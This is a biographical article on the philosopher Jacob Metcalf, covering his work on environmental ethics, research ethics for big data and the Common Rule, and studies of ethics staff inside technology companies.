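# Jacob Metcalf: a career in technology ethics and AI accountability

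## Philosophy and science studies at UC Santa Cruz

Jacob (Jake) Metcalf is an American philosopher who studies how to hold researchers and technology companies to account for the harm they may do. He completed a doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2010. He stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow in a program that taught ethics to graduate students, many of them scientists and engineers, and was assistant director of the research center that housed it. By 2015 he had moved to the research institute Data & Society, where he advised the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, and was a founding partner of the consultancy Ethical Resolve. By March 2019, according to O'Reilly's conference biography *Jake Metcalf* (2019), he was also studying how data ethics takes hold in places with little experience of research ethics, such as industry. He later led Data & Society's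 AI on the Ground program, which uses social science to analyze AI systems and assess their impact, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jacob Metcalf*. By June 2026 he had left Data & Society's staff, and its profile *Jacob Metcalf* listed him as an affiliate of the institute and as founder and chief operating officer of Eloso Intelligence.

Data & Society is an independent nonprofit institute that studies the social implications of data-centric technologies, automation and AI. Much of Metcalf's writing, there and earlier, is in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

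Metcalf's 2010 dissertation, advised by David Hoy, was titled *Ethics in the Open: Applied Ethics for Lively Worlds*, according to *Placement*, the UC Santa Cruz philosophy department's list of graduates. He told Jeff Kampfe, in *On Data Ethics* (2018), that the dissertation and much of his other graduate work dealt with environmental ethics and bioethics. He called his later move to data ethics "sort of happenstance", as opportunities came up and the subject looked likely to matter, though he had thought for some time that technology companies would need more guidance on ethical problems. He said his graduate work had given him time to think about how people resolve open-ended problems in science and technology.

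### Grizzly bears and the making of differences

*Intimacy without Proximity* (Metcalf, 2008), a paper on grizzly bears published two years before he finished the doctorate, shows how he approached such problems. It begins with a tension in environmental ethics. Ecology teaches that all life is connected, which seems to call for an ethics of unity. Yet grizzlies usually do best when people keep away from them, which seems to call for a firm line between the human and the wild. Metcalf thinks both ideas make the mistake of treating "human" and "bear", or "wild" and "domestic", as settled before any ethical thinking starts.

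One of his cases is Dirk Kempthorne, who as governor of Idaho opposed a plan to reintroduce grizzlies and called the grizzly an "anti-social, flesh-eating animal". Metcalf accepts that grizzlies eat flesh and are mostly solitary, but he objects to the moral charge, which equates a bear with a murderer. He finds the same logic among deep ecologists, environmental thinkers who reject the idea that human interests come first. Both sides assume a single natural order and derive a single moral order from it, though Kempthorne blames the bear for breaking the rules and deep ecologists blame humans.

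Metcalf instead treats humans and bears as "co-constitutive", meaning that each species has become what it is partly through its dealings with the other. Some of his evidence comes from natural history. Grizzlies shared North America with the much larger short-faced bear until about 12,000 years ago, and partly for that reason they acquired submissive gestures for avoiding a fight. Humans also evolved among predators that could kill them. The two species can therefore read each other's signals well enough to avoid most conflicts.

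Metcalf also draws on myth and politics. In an origin story of the Modoc, a Native American people of the Klamath River Basin, a family of grizzlies takes in the lost daughter of the chief of the sky spirits. She marries their eldest son, and her children are the first people. Metcalf doubts that northern peoples picked bears for such stories arbitrarily, since bears are large omnivores that live much as hunter-gatherers do. He also writes, in a deliberately provocative phrase, that bears turn up in legislatures. Kempthorne saw keeping grizzlies out of Idaho as a matter of states' rights.

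Grizzlies' history with the short-faced bear explains why they can communicate with humans, but it does not show that grizzlies and humans made each other. The myths are better evidence of influence, though mainly of bears on people. Metcalf suggests that reverence for bears may have opened up new ways of living.

Metcalf drew on two scholars at Santa Cruz whom he calls his teachers: Donna Haraway, who works in feminist science studies, and Karen Barad, a philosopher of science who trained as a theoretical physicist. He took the idea of diffraction from Haraway, who contrasts it with reflection to describe two ways of knowing. A mirror copies what is in front of it, while a diffraction pattern records how waves have interfered with one another and depends on the apparatus as well as the light. Metcalf applies this idea to wildness. People encounter the bear as a nuisance, a threat or a mystical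 presence because particular laws, stories and habits present it that way, and he asks what those laws, stories and habits do to bears and to people.

Barad uses the term "intra-action" for an encounter that gives the parties their boundaries. The more familiar word, "interaction", suggests two things whose boundaries were fixed before they met. Metcalf's best illustration comes from the anthropologist Eduardo Kohn, who studied the Runa people of the Amazon. A Runa hunter who meets a jaguar must return its gaze. If he does, the two face each other as predators, but if he doesn't, he may become prey. His body is the same in both cases, but whether he is predator or prey depends on the encounter.

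Metcalf interprets Doug Peacock's encounter with a grizzly in the same way. Peacock, a medic in the Vietnam War who became a respected lay expert on grizzlies, once raised a pistol at a large, aggressive male on the trail. He found he could not shoot, so he bowed his head and looked aside, which in bear body language signals a wish to avoid confrontation. Peacock called this granting of quarter "a transcendence". Metcalf accepts the experience but objects to the word, because transcending a boundary implies that the boundary already existed. In his view, Peacock and the bear made a new and better boundary in that moment.

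The paper's hardest case is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among the bears of Katmai National Park in Alaska and was the subject of Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man* (2005). Herzog saw only indifference in the bears' faces. Metcalf credits Treadwell with real skill in communicating with bears, and points to a scene in which he turns back an approaching bear with a change of stance and a firm voice. Metcalf blames the deaths of Treadwell and his girlfriend, Amie Huguenard, in 2003 on Treadwell's "metaphysics", a belief in a harmonious nature cleanly separate from a depraved human world. After a quarrel with airline staff, Treadwell could not stand to be around people and went back to camp in October, when the bears still foraging are the weakest and most desperate. A bear ate the couple, and two bears were shot afterwards. The belief is a plausible explanation of why Treadwell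 went back, but Metcalf puts a great deal of weight on it in explaining the deaths, given that the time of year explains much of the danger and Treadwell knew about it.

Haraway's phrase "companion species" covers animals whose close history with people has helped to shape both. Her main example is the dog, which thrives in close contact with humans. Metcalf had in mind creatures that share a long history but mostly flourish at a distance from each other, as bears and humans do, and Barad suggested calling this "intimacy without proximity". Keeping away from grizzlies can therefore be good practice even if nature and culture are not separate realms.

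Metcalf's broader complaint is that applied ethics proceeds "as if ethics is what happens after the world is settled". By the time someone asks how to treat a wild animal, the category "wild" has already strongly influenced which animals live. So he wants ethics to examine how people draw such boundaries, and whether the boundaries help both sides to flourish. He concedes that ethics would still need tools to judge which ways of living and dying are desirable, but the paper does not supply them. It also relies heavily on "flourishing" without defining the term much.

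The dissertation's title probably comes from the same line of thought. Haraway borrowed "the open" from philosophers in the tradition of Martin Heidegger and used it for the moment when two creatures must work out who they are to each other. Metcalf mentions in a footnote that he and Haraway were discussing how to rework the idea.

### The Science & Justice Training Program

At Santa Cruz, Metcalf had a chance to try this approach with working scientists. *Science & Justice* (2015), by Jenny Reardon, Metcalf and colleagues, traces this to a working group that began meeting in fall 2006, after breakfast conversations among Haraway, Barad and Reardon, a sociologist who writes about genomics. Members brought problems instead of finished talks. Two graduate students in forensic anthropology, Cris Hughes and Chelsea Juarez, were trying to identify human remains for the State of California, which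 required them to assign each body a race. Their database used racial categories from the southeastern United States, which did not match how Californians described themselves. Historians, social scientists and biologists in the group helped them analyze the problem, and the two later surveyed their profession about how it defined and used race.

Reardon and Metcalf looked for ways to give interested graduate students more solid support. In spring 2009 the group applied to the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, and the Science & Justice Training Program opened in spring 2010. Reardon and Barad led it and taught its courses until 2012, with Metcalf as postdoctoral fellow. In 2011–12 university leaders encouraged Reardon to found the Science & Justice Research Center, which became the home of both the working group and the training program. Metcalf was its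 assistant director but had left that post by 2015.

Students from any part of the university could join. They first took an introductory seminar in STS and feminist science studies, and finished it by writing an NSF-style research proposal. A panel of faculty from different fields then chose eight to ten fellows, who received two terms of funding and took a methods seminar while they developed their projects. In an early exercise, each student described an object of study for five minutes and the others said what they associated with it. When one student described carbon, the others mentioned meat eating, car use, the habit of dropping "dioxide" from "carbon dioxide", and papal indulgences. The exercise was meant to show scientists that their objects of study were political, and it gave people from distant fields something concrete to talk about.

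The most fully described project involved a solar greenhouse. Derek Padilla and Ian Carbone, doctoral students in physics, worked in a laboratory that was developing roof panels with built-in solar cells. The panels let through the light that plants use for photosynthesis and turned other wavelengths into enough electricity to run the greenhouse's fans and electronics. Padilla and Carbone realized that large industrial growers would benefit most, so they planned a pilot project to help small organic farms benefit too. They interviewed the farmers using methods from the second seminar and learned that many had deliberately avoided high technology. They dropped the pilot and instead used the greenhouse to teach students and local people about sustainable agriculture, nutrition, and light and color.

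The Science & Justice Research Center's Collaborations Group wrote *Experiments in Collaboration* (2013), an article on the program in PLOS Biology. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Science and Justice Training Program explores ethics of scientific research* (2013), names Reardon, Barad, Metcalf and seven graduate fellows as contributors. Since 1997 the NSF has asked applicants to describe the "broader impacts" of their research. The group observes that many applicants assume they know who their public is and what it wants. Padilla and Carbone had made the same assumption, but they learned from a round of interviews that they were wrong before they built something people did not want. The group uses the term "slow science" for giving doctoral students time to test such assumptions and room for projects to fail.

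The evidence for the program is limited to cases and student comments that the organizers chose themselves, with no comparison to students who took an ordinary ethics course. The organizers do report their disappointments openly. Another fellow, Kate Richerson, hoped to fill a gap in data on subsistence fishing in Sierra Leone by interviewing people there, but found too little trust on either side for the interviews to work.

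When the NSF grant ended in 2012, the organizers merged the two seminars and replaced the paid fellowships with support for student-run events. The Science & Justice Research Center's *SJRC Annual Report 2023-2024* (2025) still lists a director of teaching for the program.

### From responsibility to "response-ability"

In the 2015 article, Metcalf, Reardon, Barad and Martha Kenney, a fellow from the program's first cohort, explained more fully what was wrong with the usual teaching. They criticized training in the "responsible conduct of research", which the US National Institutes of Health first required in 1990 for students on some of its grants. These courses typically consist of lectures, case studies and online multiple-choice tests on topics such as authorship, conflicts of interest and the proper use of human subjects.

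Reardon and colleagues criticize a standard case in which an engineer must choose between two dialysis machines for a poor hospital. One has a reusable filter, which staff must sterilize in unreliable conditions, so patients risk infection. The other has cheap disposable filters, which are safer but tie the hospital to a costly and unreliable supply chain. Students weigh money against safety and defend a choice. Reardon and colleagues accept that an engineer could face this dilemma, but they object that the exercise gives students no way to ask about the patent laws and the unequal distribution of resources that produced it. This objection is very close to the one in the grizzly paper, because students begin after someone has already set the options, just as the ethicists began after someone had already defined what a bear was.

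The paper proposes replacing the idea of responsibility as rule-following with "response-ability", a term from Haraway and other feminist scholars for the ability to respond to others, which people develop through practice. Haraway developed the idea in writing about animals, and Metcalf had already used the word in 2008 for what Peacock and the bear owed each other. For laboratory work, the paper adds an idea from Barad. Scientists list their instruments and materials so that others can judge a result, and Barad would have them also list the political and social relationships that helped produce it. Ethics then becomes part of doing the research well, rather than something separate handled through consent forms and afterthoughts about "impact".

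The authors acknowledge that a single engineer cannot rewrite patent law, and they do not want to abolish the standard courses, which help to prevent plain abuse. They have a similar view of institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that review research on human subjects. These boards were created in response to real scandals, but the authors think they have become preoccupied with procedure and lost touch with how researchers work. Many scientists at Santa Cruz had come to see "ethics" as an administrative hurdle. The word "justice" interested them, which is one reason the founders chose it.

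They knew it could also sound hollow. The center's first offices had belonged to Community Studies, an activist department the university suspended during budget cuts. Soon after the move, someone wrote "oxymoronic term" under the "Science & Justice" sign. They guessed that it was a Community Studies student and thought the remark was fair.

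## Research ethics for big data, with danah boyd and Kate Crawford

Metcalf moved into data ethics through the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, a group of twenty scholars who worked from 2014 to 2016 on what researchers owe the people described in very large data sets. Its founders and directors were danah boyd, Kate Crawford, Geoffrey Bowker of UC Irvine and Helen Nissenbaum of New York University. According to VentureBeat's *The ethics of big data*, the idea for the Council came from a National Science Foundation (NSF) request for new projects on big data. The NSF (2014) awarded Data & Society $299,840 to run it.

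Boyd had founded Data & Society and was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, as was Crawford. In a much-cited 2012 article on big data, they warned that huge data sets tempt people to see patterns that aren't there. Each later wrote one of the Council's main publications with Metcalf. He held a postdoctoral post, which the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Members* places at UC Irvine, Bowker's university. He wrote background reports for the Council's meetings, including a history of ethics codes. He also wrote its 2016 letter to the US Department of Health and Human Services about the rules on human-subjects research.

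### What the Common Rule covers

Those rules are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. They govern research that the agencies conduct or fund, and most universities that regularly receive federal money apply them to all their research. The rules grew out of a law that Congress passed in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and 15 departments and agencies adopted the common version in 1991.

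The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) gives the current definitions that determine whether a study needs IRB review. The study must be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". It must also involve a living human subject. The investigator must either intervene in that person's life or interact with them to get information, or handle private, identifiable information about them. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording their behavior, or that the information would not become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily tell whose it is.

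A study that meets all these conditions may still be exempt. When the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society began work, the exemptions covered existing data that anyone could get, including by paying for it. The Council's *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data* explains that researchers with exempt studies still had to send the IRB an application that identified the risks and described how they would protect the data.

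A researcher who downloads a public data set does not interact with the people in it, and information that anyone can download is hardly private. The study may therefore have no human subjects in the legal sense, even if all its data is about people. If some of the information does count as private, the exemption for public data may still apply.

The best-known case from these years escaped review for a different reason. Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether seeing more positive or negative posts would change the mood of their own posts. Jeff Hancock, a social scientist then at Cornell University, helped analyze the results, which appeared in a scientific journal in 2014. Cornell's IRB approved his part because the data already existed when he joined, so he had not intervened with any users. Facebook had intervened, but as a private company it did not have to follow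 the Common Rule.

### The argument with Crawford

In September 2015 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed the first major revision of the Common Rule in more than two decades. The proposal would have moved most research on public data from "exempt" to a new category, "excluded", which would receive no review. In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, Metcalf and Crawford (2016) argued that this would be a serious mistake.

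They begin with the history of the rules, which mainly reflect the methods and scandals of medicine. The *Belmont Report* of 1979, which supplied the principles behind the Common Rule, separated research from ordinary medical practice. A doctor normally acts for the patient, but a doctor running a study also considers society's interests, and the patient needs to know this. Data scientists have no comparable relationship with the people in their data. Their ordinary practice also consists of repeated experiments, so it is unclear when practice stops and research begins.

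In the central step of their argument, Metcalf and Crawford challenge an assumption they find throughout the proposal, that risk depends on what kind of data researchers obtain and how they obtain it, and not on what they do with it afterwards. If that were true, data that are already public could do no further harm. But the purpose of big data methods is to learn new things from old data, often by joining data sets that were never meant to go together. Combining several harmless data sets can reveal a person's politics, sexual orientation or immigration status, so whether a data set is public is a poor guide to the risk of using it.

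New York's taxi records show that public data can be dangerous. In 2013 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission released data on 173 million rides, with the drivers' medallion numbers disguised. People soon reversed the disguise, which exposed drivers' annual incomes and allowed researchers to infer their home addresses. One analyst combined the records with celebrity blogs to track well-known actors, and predicted where visitors to strip clubs lived. Another suggested which drivers were devout Muslims by checking who stopped at prayer times. Metcalf and Crawford concede that better encoding would have made this much harder, so part of the blame lies with a technical error.

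Their opening case is a 2016 study that tested a newspaper's claim about the identity of Banksy, the pseudonymous British street artist. The researchers used geographic profiling, a statistical technique that police use to find serial killers and rapists. They searched the electoral rolls for old addresses of the man the newspaper had named and his wife, and added places where he had probably gone to school and played football. Then they compared these with the locations of Banksy's works in London and Bristol. They looked at no other suspect. In an ethical note, they wrote that they respected the man's privacy and had therefore used only public data.

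If a US university had carried out this study with federal money, it would probably have counted as research, since the researchers presented their method as a way to identify terrorists early. They named a living man, but they never contacted him or changed anything in his life, and newspapers, electoral rolls and street art are all public. The study would therefore most likely have had no human subject under the rule. Even if an IRB had decided that the man's link to a secret identity was private, the study could still have qualified for the exemption for public data. Yet its purpose was to expose something he may have wanted to hide, and it also involved his wife.

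Metcalf and Crawford conclude that the rules should focus on how researchers use data. They want IRBs to keep that role in universities, and companies to take review more seriously. In line with Metcalf's earlier work on grizzlies, they expect ideas about who is a "data subject" to develop along with research methods, and they do not offer a fixed definition. They followed one rule of their own, leaving the suspected artist's name out of the paper because they did not need it.

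### The burden of review

Social scientists had complained about IRBs for decades, and Metcalf and Crawford take the complaints seriously. In 1979 the sociologist Troy Duster and two colleagues pointed to a study of racial discrimination in housing that required interviews with landlords. If researchers had to get the landlords' informed consent, those who discriminated would know to hide it. In a later medical case, a team found that a simple checklist for inserting catheters in intensive care saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months. The team then faced penalties for not obtaining consent from every patient and practitioner, although the checklist contained only commonly accepted steps.

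The legal scholar Michelle Meyer applied this kind of worry to internet companies. They routinely run A/B tests, which give some users the existing version of a service (A) and others a new one (B). Meyer argued that people suffer from an "A/B illusion" in which they object to the experiment but never ask whether the existing version is any good. Heavy regulation, she argued, would then protect untested practices and discourage companies from finding out what those practices do.

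Metcalf and Crawford agree that the old distinction between research and practice does not suit A/B testing, but they reply that regulation also serves to gain the public's trust. They argue that researchers earned that trust, and with it the freedom to govern themselves, by accepting enforceable rules, and that data scientists will need to do the same. This is a good reason to have some form of review, but it does not answer Meyer's point about version A, because a board that examines only proposed changes would not review existing practices.

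Metcalf and Crawford also accept that academics should be able to study public data sets, partly to learn how risky they are. One of their examples is a Brazilian study that matched a financial institution's data with Twitter profiles and found that people with similar access to credit tended to cluster together. Lenders could use this finding to judge people by their friends, but researchers could also use it to detect and reduce such discrimination.

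The Banksy study raises a problem for their proposal, because its researchers told Metcalf and Crawford that an independent ethics board had reviewed it. The two suspect the board approved the study because the data were public. If so, sending more studies to boards would achieve little unless the boards also changed their standards.

### The final rule

The agencies published the revised rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, in the Federal Register in January 2017. They dropped the "excluded" category, and research on public data went back to being exempt. Many of the roughly 50 commenters on this part of the proposal had asked for that.

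On the main question, however, the agencies disagreed with Metcalf and Crawford. They kept the assumption about public data, reasoning that "IRB review would not reduce the risk" when information is already public. They also widened the exemption to cover data that do not yet exist when a study begins. One commenter had asked for a ban on re-identifying people in public data sets. The final rule includes such a ban, but it applies to a separate exemption for researchers who record private information without identifiers, not to the exemption for public data.

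Two other changes come closer to what Metcalf and Crawford wanted. The old definition of a human subject applied when researchers "obtain" identifiable private information about someone, while the new one also applies when they use, analyze or "generate" it. That could include inferring a private fact from several data sets, though the exemption may still apply if the sources are public. The agencies must also consult experts on re-identification and reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years. They have to list any techniques that researchers should treat as producing identifiable information.

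### The Council's recommendations

The Council had meanwhile summed up its two years of discussions in *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society*, a 2016 white paper by Metcalf, Council project coordinator Emily Keller, and boyd. Its main finding was that the familiar ideas and institutions of research ethics do not match the way big data research works. For example, researchers obtain informed consent when they collect data, but people may reuse the data for years and in ways that nobody could have described at the start.

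The members could not agree on whether data science should fall under the Common Rule at all, but they agreed that any regulation should consider what researchers will or could do with a data set. The white paper also expresses more doubt about IRBs than the article with Crawford. IRBs are allowed to consider only harm to individuals, so a board could not object to a study like the Brazilian one on the grounds that it might hurt borrowers as a group. Metcalf and colleagues still thought it indispensable to pause for independent review. They suggested adding data experts to IRB panels, trying other kinds of review, and repeating the review as a project develops.

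The Council also urged the NSF to raise ethics in its calls for proposals, having looked at projects in the NSF's big data program and found little about ethics beyond the compulsory section on broader impacts. It asked for teaching cases based on dilemmas that researchers had faced, and commissioned some itself, including one about whether academics should use data that hackers stole from the crowdfunding site Patreon and released publicly. The white paper also names the Santa Cruz program where Metcalf had taught as a model for bringing ethics into technical courses.

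Metcalf and colleagues discussed review boards for companies that would include members of the affected public, but warned that voluntary review would be hard to enforce. They also acknowledged that nobody had a good way to weigh a tiny risk to each person in a study of an enormous number of people.

Members of the Council turned some of this into practical advice in *Ten Simple Rules for Responsible Big Data Research* (2017), an article in PLOS Computational Biology. The geographer Matthew Zook was the lead author, and the co-authors included Metcalf, boyd, Crawford and Keller. The first rule is to recognize that data are people and can do harm, and the last is to know when to break the other rules.

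### PERVADE

Metcalf's next large project, Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research (PERVADE), was meant to collect some of the evidence the white paper had called for about risks and about what people expect. Data & Society (2017) announced that the NSF had awarded $3 million to the four-year, six-institution project. Katie Shilton of the University of Maryland led it, and Metcalf was Data & Society's member of the team. "Pervasive data" is the team's term for the rich personal information that phones, sensors and online platforms produce. According to PERVADE's *The Project*, the team wanted to know how to measure the risks of using such data, how people feel about the reuse of their data, and how to adapt existing ethics codes to computational research.

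Metcalf led the part on informal ethics, with Shilton and Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado. IRBs often do not review computing research, so other people end up making the ethical decisions. PERVADE's *Computing Research Communities* cites conference committees, which can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Metcalf's group planned to study how researchers decide which rules to follow and who influences those decisions. The white paper had already identified a weakness of conference committees: they see a study only after the researchers have done it.

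One of the project's surveys asked social media researchers about research ethics. Shilton later summed up the result as "no one agreed", according to the University of Maryland College of Information's *A Murky World*. If that is right, informal norms are a weak substitute for review, because a researcher's choices will depend heavily on which colleagues are nearby. The team later built an online tool to help researchers make ethical decisions.

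In another study relevant to the argument about public data, Sarah Gilbert, Jessica Vitak and Shilton showed American Facebook users short descriptions of imaginary research projects and asked how comfortable they felt with them. They varied the details between descriptions to separate the effect of each one. Both the researcher's field and the type of content affected people's comfort. This supports Metcalf and Crawford's view that people care about how others use their data, although discomfort is not the same as harm.

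Metcalf also took the argument back to the regulators in a 2019 talk on unexpected risks in data and AI research, at a workshop of the federal Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the Common Rule (PERVADE, *Selected Publications*). He co-wrote the project's manifesto for trustworthy research, *Excavating Awareness and Power in Data Science* (Shilton, Moss and colleagues, 2021), which is addressed to researchers who use pervasive data. By then much of his own work for PERVADE was about companies, including a 2019 article with Emanuel Moss and boyd on the people who handle ethics inside them.

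## Ethical Resolve and the study of ethics work inside technology companies

While Metcalf studied research ethics, he also sold ethics advice to companies through his consultancy, Ethical Resolve. The firm was in business by 2015, though its starting date is unclear. O'Reilly's conference biography lists him as its founder, while the radio station KCRW calls him a co-founder and Steven Tiell of the consulting firm Accenture calls him "a founding partner". The AI Founders Podcast introduces another ethicist, Ben Roome, as co-founder, so Metcalf did not start the firm alone.

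A 2018 speaker page that describes Metcalf as a Data & Society researcher lists training programs, market intelligence and organizational assessments as the firm's services, and Facebook, Accenture and the engineering association IEEE as clients. Roome said on the podcast that no company is inherently ethical, but that some can make ethical decisions reliably and at scale. He also argued that responsible practices bring in revenue and reduce costs.

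Accenture Labs' *Building digital trust* (2016), a public result of Metcalf's work with Accenture, offers 12 principles for companies that want to write their own code of data ethics. Tiell credits Metcalf with input on them. The second principle is that what people do with a data set matters more than what type of data it is, which Metcalf and Crawford also argued that year. *Building digital trust* also advises companies to be wary of collecting data for its own sake, to treat the law as a minimum, and to put products through ethical review.

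The report opens with the example of a dating app whose developers had to get users to spend more time on it. They found that engagement correlated strongly with ethnic and racial biases, and released a matching algorithm that reinforced those biases. Accenture presents ethics largely as good business, since customers' trust sets a brand apart from competitors.

### What an ethicist in a company should do

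Metcalf told Kampfe in 2018 that companies such as Xerox and Microsoft had long employed social scientists, but mainly to help develop products. He thought they also needed people to help with governance, particularly with reasoning carefully through ethical problems. He said an on-site ethicist should be someone who works through design questions with the engineers, "not someone to tell you what to do".

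Metcalf thought the main skill was seeing context. Engineers can agree that small design decisions affect people's lives and still not notice when they are making one that will. They can learn to notice by working through case studies, or by reading an article a week and discussing it over lunch, but employers rarely give them time. Metcalf did not expect companies to reform themselves this way. He called regulation "absolutely critical" because companies would not change how they make money from data unless someone forced them to or gave them a reason.

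Data & Society's profile lists Metcalf as chair of the ethics subgroup of IEEE P7000, a project to develop a standard for how engineers should address ethical concerns while they design a system. The project began in September 2016, according to IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016), and A. Hessami chaired the whole working group. IEEE published the standard in 2021. Digital Watch's *IEEE launches standard addressing ethical concerns during system design* describes it as a method for analyzing the values at stake in a system and translating them into design requirements. The profile gives Metcalf's role in the present tense, but IEEE SA, the association's standards body, lists no active projects for the working group.

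### "Owning Ethics"

The principles and the standard are both attempts to turn values into procedures. Metcalf and Emanuel Moss studied what happens to ethics when companies do this. Moss was a doctoral candidate in anthropology at the CUNY Graduate Center and worked with Metcalf at Data & Society and on PERVADE, according to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), an account of a seminar they gave at the AI institute. The two later wrote about impact assessment together.

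In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd use the term "ethics owner" for an employee responsible for ethics in a technology company. In corporate jargon, the owner of a project oversees it across the organization, usually without being the only person responsible for it. The researchers interviewed 17 people who had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Two were outspoken workers with no supervisory duties, and the rest were team leaders or other senior staff whose jobs included some responsibility for ethics. Most had strong technical backgrounds. The researchers also drew on their own fieldwork, including meetings of ethics owners.

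One woman they interviewed worked for a company that sells software to other businesses. She gave talks, ran closed workshops for people in similar jobs and reviewed her company's products. She had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for rejecting problematic customers. The authors found it remarkable that a company would pay someone to spend so much of her time criticizing its industry.

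Nearly all the interviewees said their jobs existed largely because of outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in the 2016 US election. But they had no established methods to follow, and often struggled to say how their company defined ethics or which department should handle it. They tended to look for gaps between existing departments, so ethics came to mean whatever the company was "not yet doing but is capable of doing", which left out anything that would require a different kind of company.

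Metcalf and colleagues explain the danger with an idea from the anthropologist Jarrett Zigon. People mostly follow moral habits without thinking about them, until a crisis makes the habits untenable. They then have to think about ethics. Nobody can live in crisis forever, so they settle into a new routine. Ideally, an ethics owner helps colleagues reach a better routine. Metcalf and his colleagues worry that companies will return too soon to something like the old one, and they blame three beliefs common in the industry.

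**Meritocracy** is the belief that success reflects ability. It encourages people who are good at building software to assume that they are also good at judging its effects on society. Engineers may decide that a feared harm is technically unrealistic, and may find it easy to dismiss legislators who don't understand the details. Codes of ethics, checklists and training fit this belief because they rely on the good judgment of individual engineers. If something goes wrong, the company can blame an individual.

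**Technological solutionism** is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A senior management consultant told the researchers that an AI system would have no issues if the company had prepared its data properly and checked it for fairness. Moss later objected at the Stanford seminar that many of the hardest problems come from "products that work exactly as intended".

**Market fundamentalism** is the belief that a free market will recognize and reward the best ideas. It leads ethics owners to propose only what won't hurt profits. One research leader said people ignore a review process if they see it as a roadblock that adds no value, "because they don't have to". An executive feared losing out to competitors by following rules that did not yet exist. Another interviewee made the business case that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money".

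Even well-meant procedures can fail under these conditions. Metcalf and colleagues compare technology companies with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account. NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly, and by doing so gradually came to accept signs of danger as normal. NASA had clear limits, such as loss of life, while technology companies have no formal list of things they must not break. The companies also copy one another, and they learn mostly from public scandals because they rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Metcalf and colleagues use the term "blinkered isomorphism" for the way companies in the same industry grow alike and end up with the same blind spots.

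The interviews are good evidence of how ethics owners understand their jobs, but they can't show how often an ethics owner stops or changes a product. The 17 people interviewed were at large companies and were chosen because they work on ethics or care about it, so they are not a cross-section of the industry.

### The "Ethics Owners" report

Moss and Metcalf (2020), in the Data & Society report *Ethics Owners*, again combined interviews with ethnographic observation. Data & Society's summary does not give the number of interviews, but Stanford HAI's notice for a May 2020 seminar, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf* (2020), says the two had interviewed "dozens" of ethics owners, compared with 17 people for the earlier article.

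The report describes how ethics owners borrow from medical research ethics, business ethics and the professional codes of engineers, though none of these covers everything they have to do (summarized in Fancy, 2021, *The Ethics Owners*). They also have trouble moving good practice from one product to another. Moss and Metcalf trace many of the ethics owners' difficulties to a mismatch between the industry's skill at solutions that work at any scale and ethical harms that depend heavily on context. Even within one company, a process that suits one team may not suit the next, and companies that sell to consumers need different practices from those that sell to other businesses.

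Moss gave an example in *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*, an interview with Molly Wood for the radio program *Marketplace Tech*. A ride-share company knows a lot about how a change to its app affects its customers, but very little about people who depend on public transportation and never open the app, even though more ride-share cars in their neighborhood may affect them too. An ethics owner is supposed to consider these people but has almost no data about them. Many companies try to fill such gaps by gathering staff to imagine what could go wrong. Moss said this works badly when the people affected live very differently from the staff.

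Ethics owners also struggle to show results, because nobody has a good measure of the harm they prevent. They find it easier to argue for changes that limit harm than for changes that would benefit users. Their own values may conflict with their employer's. Moss and Metcalf concluded that ethics owners can't resolve these tensions, and that their job is to manage them while protecting the company's profits.

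They recommended that ethics owners publish case studies, discuss failures, work with civil society groups and push for measures that give credit for social benefit and justice. Some ethics owners were already sharing cases semi-secretly at informal gatherings. Moss wanted regular meetings where employees could speak frankly without first asking the press department. The call for new measures is in some tension with the 2019 article, which had warned that a culture built around metrics makes it harder to object. But most of their interviewees wanted such measures, and without them an ethics owner has little to show at an annual performance review.

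### Advising companies and studying them

Metcalf was therefore studying likely customers for his firm. When he and Moss presented the research at an industry conference in March 2019, the program listed Moss under Data & Society and Metcalf under Ethical Resolve.

The arrangement plausibly had advantages, since companies guard information about their mistakes and ethics owners may speak more openly to someone who knows the work and its limits. Metcalf and his colleagues do not say whether his consulting led to any of the interviews.

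The consultancy also created a potential conflict of interest, because a consultant has reasons not to offend possible clients and to conclude that companies need more of what he sells. *Owning Ethics* names the NSF and the Wenner-Gren Foundation as funders and thanks Roome for reading a draft, but it does not mention Ethical Resolve or Roome's role in it. Because the interviewees are anonymous, readers can't tell whether any worked for a client. Anonymity is normal in such research, but a sentence about the consultancy would have helped readers judge the findings.

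There is little sign that Metcalf softened his criticism of the industry. In 2018, the year the speaker page named Facebook as a client, he told Kampfe that the company had had "almost no governance" over what outsiders could do on its platform. *Owning Ethics* criticizes reliance on codes and statements of principle, although he had helped Accenture with such a document. But Accenture's principles also call for ethical review and regular governance, which depend less on one engineer's judgment.

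A broader charge is that corporate ethics work is mainly public relations, or "ethics-washing". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) argues that companies have absorbed ethics into their usual business and look for cheap reforms that provide a "veneer of ethical behavior". It does not accuse Metcalf of this, and quotes *Owning Ethics* as support. There, Metcalf and colleagues reported an engineer's admission that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results", and concluded that companies were learning to perform ethics without changing their structure. They saw no reason to doubt that the people doing the work meant well.

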